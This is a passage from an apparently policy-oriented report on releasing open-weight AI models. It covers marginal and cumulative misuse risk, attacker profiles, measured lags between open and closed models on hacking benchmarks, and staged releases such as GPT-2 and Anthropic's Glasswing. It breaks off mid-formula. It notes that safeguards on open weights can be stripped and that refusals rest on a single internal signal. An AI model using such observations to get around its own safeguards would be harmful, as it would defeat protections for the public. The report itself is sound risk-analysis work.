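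Supporters of judging models by marginal risk can reply that the total doesn't have to rise, because defences improve too. If defenders cut attackers' success by about 9% between releases, they cancel each 10% increase. That is correct, but a developer that relies on this argument needs evidence that defences are keeping up. Supporters can also say that blocking the fifth release does nothing about the first four. That is also correct, and it is a reason for someone other than the developers to track the total.

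### How the kind of attacker changes the result

How much a model raises an attacker's chance of success depends on the attacker's abilities. A novice may still fail for lack of laboratory skills, while a government weapons programme might succeed without the model. Someone between these extremes may gain the most. A developer therefore has to calculate the product separately for each kind of attacker and add up the results.

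Zhang's taxonomy, published in August 2026, describes attackers by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Zhang illustrates it with two invented attackers, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who wants to build a weapon and a small criminal group that hacks for money.

| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
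| Knowledge of the field | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | 1 of 5 (works alone) | 2 of 5 (five people, informal leadership) |
| Equipment and facilities | 2 of 4 (shared university laboratory) | 3 of 4 (hacking tools, rented infrastructure) |
| Money | 1 of 5 (under $1,000) | 3 of 5 ($50,000 to $1 million) |
| Time | 4 of 5 (one to six months) | 2 of 5 (a day to a week) |

The researcher already knows the biology, so a model that only knows more biology would help them little, but one that plans long projects well could help a lot. Zhang would therefore give the model planning tasks and recruit participants with doctorates. The criminals know little about their targets, so Zhang would measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions. A test designed for the criminals could easily miss how the model helps the researcher.

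Publishing a model's weights makes skill with AI models less important, because unskilled attackers can download a copy that doesn't refuse requests. A developer assessing the risk can still give some consideration to these attackers' lack of laboratories.

Zhang also surveyed how the safety policies of 12 developers describe potential attackers. The company Magic was unusually precise, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published such descriptions. Zhang writes that developers who imagine different attackers are measuring a model's added effect from different baselines.

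### What the November 2026 framework asks of developers

The most detailed guidance for open-weight developers is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in November 2026. It calls on developers to compare a model with existing tools and closed models, alongside a worst-case test. The amount of checking depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones:

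- above them, the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring
- level with them, standardised tests and shared safety guidance
- well below them, simplified tests and self-governance

Developers then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a line set in advance, and the developer suspends the release. Z.ai and Concordia AI want the limits set lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer loses control of the weights once they are published.

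They also tell developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data or methods, the model's design, its abilities as an agent, or the form of release. To deal with the cumulative problem, developers should periodically review whether the trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

Fixed red lines and cumulative reviews address much of the objection about small steps. However, the three levels of checking depend on how a model compares with the best closed models, which keep improving. A model that needed an outside audit in 2026 could qualify for simplified tests a year or two later with the same abilities. That makes sense only if defences have improved by then. The guidance is also voluntary, doesn't specify how often to review cumulative risk, and comes partly from a company whose own releases it would cover.

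### The first developer at a new level

Marginal risk is most useful to a developer that is catching up, because that developer can test its model against similar ones that people have already downloaded. The first developer to publish at a new level has no similar model to compare with, so the whole jump in ability counts as marginal risk. That developer has to estimate how much harm the new ability would do, which is difficult and which a comparison normally makes unnecessary. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers. Such dangers are most likely with an ability that the public has never had.

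A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The first raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80%, the second raises it to 96%, and the third to 99.2%. The third can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, but the first can't use that excuse because it adds 80.

The first developer can still compare its model with closed models of similar ability. If attackers regularly get past the safeguards on those models, publishing the weights adds less risk. The developer might also argue that a rival would soon have published an equivalent model anyway. If the rival would have done so six months later, publishing first adds about six months of misuse and gives defenders about six months less to prepare. Both figures rise to about three years if no rival would have published for that long.

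## Measuring how quickly open models catch up

A developer that says a rival would soon have published an equivalent model needs evidence of how quickly such models appear. The usual evidence is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI also uses the lag to judge how long defenders have to prepare before criminals can download a model as capable as the best closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about seven, largely because people measure different things.

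### How to calculate a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates this with an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier, so Moonshot took 64 days to catch up. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, which is how old the best freely available ability was by then.

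The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered the model in its own apps from 24 October, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Counting to that day would shorten the lag to 53 days, but nobody could download the weights until November. For closed models, Raschka counts only those that the public can use. Including models that a company shares with a few partners, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, can make the lag longer.

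The choice of test can affect the measured lag more than any of this. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and AISI and CAISI each compared it with closed models in two ways. The lags below use Epoch AI's release dates for the closed models.

| Comparison | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Its release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
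| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days (6.1 months) |
| AISI, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days (6.7 months) |

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's figures come from its first public comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the open-weight model best at hacking when it came out.

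The short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what unfamiliar compiled code does, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It sorted them by the experience they usually call for:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little experience of security
- 25 for people with roughly one to three years in the field
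- 19 for people with three to ten years
- 8 for people with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at a task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model matched the same closed models as before.

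For the long test, AISI used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest hacking models even then. V4 Pro's lag on this attack was therefore longer than seven months, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4 Pro.

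AISI gives the long test less weight because it has only a few ranges. The test also doesn't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. This matters once the weights are published, because a better scaffold might help with the second problem. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on well-defended companies. But these conditions were the same for open and closed models, so they affect the measured lag less.

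The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which may partly make up for its weakness. AISI didn't use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, so actual costs may vary.

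In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The new range was therefore a clear improvement for open models, though it was based on two models. AISI made no special effort to maximise either model's performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that the result didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability had jumped in April.

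In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, a lag of about five months, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. The comparison may slightly understate Moonshot's progress, because the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

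Neither of those models completed AISI's hardest range. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported a week earlier that two closed models, with their hacking safeguards turned off, solved what was then its hardest range in every run they completed. Nobody had planted a route into that network for them to find. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could do the same in the first half of 2027.

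### What CAISI measured

CAISI put GLM-5.2 on a common scale with other models by using item response theory, a method from human testing that works out how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for the overall estimate and fitted a separate one for hacking. On its charts, a model that is 400 points stronger than another has ten times the odds of success. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of completing a task, the stronger one has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

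A single number for ability hides large differences between subjects. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
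| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public code | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics problems have become too easy to tell these models apart, which makes GLM-5.2 appear to have caught up completely. PortBench is more revealing because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so a developer can't have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

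### Why Epoch's figures look different

The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models were three months behind on average, a gap of about 7 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. On this measure, the lag in general ability grew slightly over the same period that AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink.

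Raschka's figures don't show a steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, was 175. The case that open models are closing the gap therefore depends heavily on hacking tests and on the choice of models.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag in hacking that looks longer than AISI's, but most of the difference seems to come from the end date used to measure it. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), which OpenAI released on 5 March and 23 April. Epoch compared the models in mid-October, about six to seven months after those releases. Counting to the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due, gives a lag of four to six months, which agrees well with AISI's. Mantell and Stewart caution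 that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The lag also depends on the kind of ability tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. It also includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. That longer lag applies to anyone who wants to run a model on an ordinary home computer.

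Two indices can show different lags for the same models. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post from June 2026, compares a chart made with Epoch's index to a similar one made with an index from Artificial Analysis. The lag collapses at the end of the Artificial Analysis chart but not on Epoch's. The post gives Epoch's use of item response theory as the reason to prefer its index.

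An estimate for a single model can also be very uncertain. Epoch gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level the previous November, so the lag was about five months. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than those margins suggest, because an error in the scale would affect all the models' scores together. But a difference of one month between two published lags is still too small to mean much.

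Points don't convert neatly into months, either. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months of progress, yet Epoch reports a lag of four. One possible reason is that the frontier rises in jumps. A strong new closed model widens the gap in points on the day it comes out, whereas the lag is measured at a level that open models have already matched.

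### From months to capability

What a lag means for the tasks an agent can do depends on how fast closed models are improving. If the length of task they can complete doubles every *D* months, an open-weight model that is *L* months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a six-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4. Faisal reports a shorter doubling time on METR's tasks, about 3.6 months.

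| Lag | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times shorter | 1.8 times shorter |
| 4 months | 1.8 times shorter | 2.2 times shorter |
| 6 months | 2.4 times shorter | 3.2 times shorter |
| 7 months | 2.8 times shorter | 3.8 times shorter |

According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is 40 hours and the doubling time is 3.6 months, an open-weight model four to seven months behind would manage tasks that take a person about 10 to 19 hours. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that progress is smooth and that a lag measured on other tests also applies to METR's tasks.

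Researchers have also measured the lag by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. In a study that Jack Clark describes in the newsletter Import AI, ten security professionals helped estimate how long 291 hacking tasks take a human expert. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours, and Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind them. This lag is within AISI's range, although the tasks and the model were different.

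The formula also shows that the lag can shrink without the difference in ability shrinking. The middle of AISI's old range was eight months, and the middle of the new one is five and a half. If the doubling time fell from 6.8 months to 4.7 over the same period, open-weight models would have been behind in task length by a factor of about 2.25 both times.

### How open-weight developers catch up

The recent gains came largely from post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from huge amounts of text. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it wrote that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3" and that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Maier infers that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appears to share its base with Kimi K3. Moonshot reports that it used substantially more computing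 power for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Z.ai's announcements of the two GLM models were 59 days apart, so a developer with a good base model can close part of the gap in about two months, without the time and expense of training a new base.

Some post-training material may come from American models, through the distillation that Amodei wants to stop. Distillation can be a cheap way to acquire skills that the closed developer had to work out for itself. Truth on the Market reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also warned that "open source is not open season on American IP".

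Both accusers have an interest in the matter, and neither complaint shows how much of any Chinese model's ability came from copying. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 doesn't settle that question, because post-training data can include another model's answers. The developer of a closed model can look for suspicious patterns in its customers' requests, but outsiders can't check those records or the accused company's training data.

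Timing is weak evidence about how much of a model's improvement came from copying. A company can't start to copy a closed model until it has access to it, and it then needs time to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps 53 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Copying Fable 5.1 in that time would be possible but tight, so it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier closed models.

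Developers also learn from one another's methods. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading laboratory pulled ahead with a new approach, which others then worked out and reproduced. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the benchmarks themselves, using different ones for each era because old benchmarks stop distinguishing new models. They found that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

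Three eras give only two such halvings, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of models was subjective. The pattern they describe is still useful to forecasters, because it means that a lag measured just after a laboratory has found a new approach will be much longer than one measured a year later. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the next lag will be like the last.

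Most open-weight developers are Chinese, which puts them at a disadvantage in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China lacks both the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. David Sacks, by contrast, estimated in June that the US led by only six to nine months.

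The record fits both views. Epoch finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than 14. Limited computing power may have kept Chinese companies from taking the lead, but they have still followed within months. Plentiful computing power also doesn't guarantee a strong open-weight model. Amazon has far more of it than Moonshot, but Amazon's Ergo was about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's count.

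### What a short lag can hide

Developers know which benchmarks customers look at and can train their models to do well on them. An open model trained this way can match a closed model's benchmark scores but do worse at unfamiliar work. PortBench suggests that this happened to some extent with GLM-5.2. Epoch's staff saw something similar when they gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with one attempt at each and no human help. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but Mantell and Stewart write that open-weight models struggled even with those.

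A model can also be a short time behind in general ability but far behind on a particular dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% on a joint British and American hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A developer or government worried about one kind of misuse needs to know the lag for that skill, because the general figure can understate or overstate it.

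All these lags are counted from the day a closed model was released or went to outside testers, but laboratories use their models internally before then. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimated this internal lead from a chart in METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Between late February and late September, the best model that most Anthropic employees could use was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 points on an index called AECI. If a point on that index represents about as much progress as a point on Epoch's, the lead was a little over four months. An open-weight model four months behind the public frontier would then be about eight months behind what Anthropic's staff were using.

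danielms links to the same METR assessment in support of the claim that this gap is probably widening. Brinton's average can't confirm that, because an average over seven months doesn't show a trend. Chinese laboratories may be holding stronger models back as well. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume otherwise.

A shrinking public lag is weak evidence that open developers are speeding up. The lag is counted from a closed model's release, so it will also shrink if closed laboratories start holding their models back for longer. The public lag is still the right measure for judging misuse, because criminals can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it.

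### The lead over other open-weight developers

To work out how long withholding a model would delay an equivalent open-weight one, a developer has to estimate its lead over other companies that publish weights, which can be much shorter than the distance to closed models. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out on 16 June. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3 at the end of July, and Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, well above the 21.4% that CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, it would have delayed open-weight models of that ability by about six weeks, assuming that Moonshot kept to its plan.

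Giving up a release would gain only six weeks of protection, but Moonshot could say the same about GLM-5.3, which arrived a month later. The two companies would have achieved more by agreeing to wait. Such leads also vary in length. On 3 December, Raschka still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, a month after Moonshot published it.

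## Running a closed stage before publishing the weights

A developer that is a few weeks or months ahead of its rivals can spend that time learning how people use its model and helping defenders prepare for it. During this closed stage, the model runs only on machines the developer controls. The practice grew out of OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, although that release worked rather differently.

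### GPT-2 and the first staged release

GPT-2 was an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI wasn't sure whether criminals could use it for phishing emails. OpenAI published the smallest of the model's four sizes, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models got larger.

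Anyone could download each version as it came out, so none of these stages was closed in the sense used here. OpenAI held back only the larger versions and used the smaller ones to judge what the larger ones might do. It also had four universities and institutes study the model. According to OpenAI, Cornell studied how readily people believe the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its text after the model was fine-tuned.

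Respondents in Cornell's survey gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small increase from the 774-million version to the full model as a reason to publish. But Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector also caught only about 95% of the full model's text. The company had written in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. OpenAI still published the full model, partly to help others study detection.

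It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some talk of spam and phishing. That was weak reassurance, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the copies they downloaded. Holding back the full model was becoming less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated it too and would publish his version, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Larger models came out that autumn, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete example to learn from. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of its own model, Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

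OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an interface in 2020 and kept the weights. OpenAI (2024) later explained to the US government that it is hard to predict what people will do with a model, and that a developer can restrict an interface if harmful uses turn up. The company also wanted the revenue. After that, "staged release" usually meant widening access to a single model, whether or not the developer eventually published the weights. The term now fits almost any gradual launch.

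The interface also gave OpenAI evidence of misuse that it couldn't have got from GPT-2's downloads. Together with Microsoft, OpenAI detected state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and cut off their access. OpenAI pointed out that it couldn't have done this if the weights had been public. A developer that wants to publish therefore needs to offer the model through an interface first, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and release the weights later, as it did with GPT-2.

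### From defenders' access to published weights

In 2026, Thinking Machines proposed giving access first to people who can strengthen defences, then to the public under monitoring, and only then publishing the weights. It hasn't yet said what evidence should justify each step, so the conditions in the last column are suggestions.

| Stage | Who gets access | Evidence it produces | What could justify the next step |
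|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders' access | Vetted security teams, through an interface | Which flaws the model finds in real systems and how fast their owners fix them | Owners have fixed most of the serious flaws and users have installed the fixes |
| Vetted fine-tuning | Defenders who retrain the model on the developer's machines | How much further training improves the model, and whether it yields useful defensive tools | Retraining doesn't bring the model up to the danger threshold |
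| Access to the internals | Vetted safety researchers | How easily the safeguards come off and what the model can do without them | Outside results agree with the developer's own worst-case test |
| Monitored public use | Anyone with an account | What kinds of misuse people attempt | Existing defences would stop those attempts without the provider's help |
| Published weights | Everyone | Reports of incidents, and research nobody had planned | Nothing further to decide for this model, but lessons for the next |

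Thinking Machines already sells a hosted service for the fine-tuning stage, called Tinker, and argues that it captures most of the benefits of openness. Defenders have used fine-tuning to build useful things. For example, the team that won a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a fine-tuned model to find and fix software flaws. But a malicious customer can also do more harm with fine-tuning access than with a plain interface, though less than with published weights.

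Researchers need access to a model's internals to study how its safeguards work. They discovered that refusals depend on a single internal signal, and mostly on the first few words of an answer, only because they could examine the internals of open models. Thinking Machines compares such work to crash-testing cars. If testers find that a model's safeguards fail during the closed stage, the developer can still change the model before publishing the weights.

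At each point, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and move fast enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. It doesn't regard the stages as a fixed sequence or promise that they will end in publication. So far this is mostly a plan. The company gave a different reason for publishing Inkling, which was that people could already download models at least as strong.

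*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes permanent tiers of access as well as temporary stages. Developers could still publish most models openly. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, where they could not copy its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

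Downloads for vetted researchers are the weakest part of this proposal. Meta tried something similar with the first LLaMA, which leaked within a week. If one recipient leaks the file, access is no longer restricted. The sandbox is much easier to defend, because the weights stay where they are, and it would meet many of the same research needs.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic ran the largest trial of early access for defenders, though it had no plan to publish the model's weights. In April 2026 its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

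On 7 April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to defenders because it expected other developers to have similar models before long. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it aimed to eventually offer closed models of that class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

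The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws there, and maintainers had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably excludes unpatched ones.

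In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the company's later claim that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check either number.

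More of the open-source work can be checked. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had risen from 6% to 12%. About 33,000 more candidate flaws had not reached a maintainer, because checking them takes skilled people.

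Critics consider this a poor return. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to how a fix is defined, since 217 flaws are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products. That last point matters because a company can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

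Some of the criticism is harder to answer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service by November. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Withholding them protects users until a patch is out, but it also prevents outsiders from checking much of what the company says the closed stage achieved.

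VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

Defenders outside the programme had less to gain. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in May that no contract should stop a participant from warning others about urgent risks. A developer planning a closed stage should decide at the start whether participants may share such warnings, because a flaw in shared software threatens many organisations that have no access to the model.

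In October Anthropic merged the project into a wider programme with three tiers of vetted access. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, Anthropic's safeguards stopped the model at the first prompt every time for ordinary users. They blocked 46 tasks for users in the defensive tier and none for authorised attack testers. For those testers, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. A company that ends its closed stage by publishing the weights gives up these distinctions, and everyone can then use the model as only the authorised testers could before.

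### How long to wait

A closed stage gives defenders time to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its unrestricted availability. AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls such periods "adaptation buffers", an idea described in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she considers using these periods well more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep a capability from spreading at all. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

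Defenders can have time to prepare before the developer's own closed stage begins, because another company may already have shown what such models can do. That time helps only if they act. A company that keeps its weights on a server for three months and gives nobody access delays the danger but does little to reduce it.

To see what a delay can achieve, suppose that the owners of exposed systems patch half of the remaining ones every 30 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

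2^(−t/30)

A 14-day delay then leaves 72% of systems exposed, and a 120-day delay leaves 6%. The first month of delay protects half of the systems, while the fourth protects only another 6%.

Glasswing suggests that it is optimistic to expect the number of unpatched flaws to halve every 30 days. Anthropic had counted 1,596 reports, and 164 days later, on 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 flaws. Even if all of those patches were for the first 1,596 flaws, they would cover 39% of them, whereas halving every 30 days would have covered 98%. Patching 39% in 164 days means that the number of unpatched flaws halves about every 227 days.

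| Delay | Still exposed, halving every 30 days | Still exposed, halving every 227 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 72% | 96% |
| 45 days | 35% | 87% |
| 90 days | 13% | 76% |
| 120 days | 6% | 69% |

The slower rate is only a rough guide. Some reports were false alarms or trivial bugs that nobody will patch, and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. Large companies probably move faster. But a flaw counts as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and users may take much longer to install it.

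Software companies have long faced a similar choice. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. If the patch takes two weeks to write, the researcher publishes after about 59 days. By this standard, a two-week closed stage would end around the time the average fix was ready, before most users had installed it.

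The right delay also depends on what the public loses by waiting. Let *D* be the damage attackers would do each day with the weights if nobody had patched anything, and *B* the benefit that the public loses each day without them. Another day's wait is worthwhile as long as D × 2^(−t/30) is greater than *B*, so the best delay is

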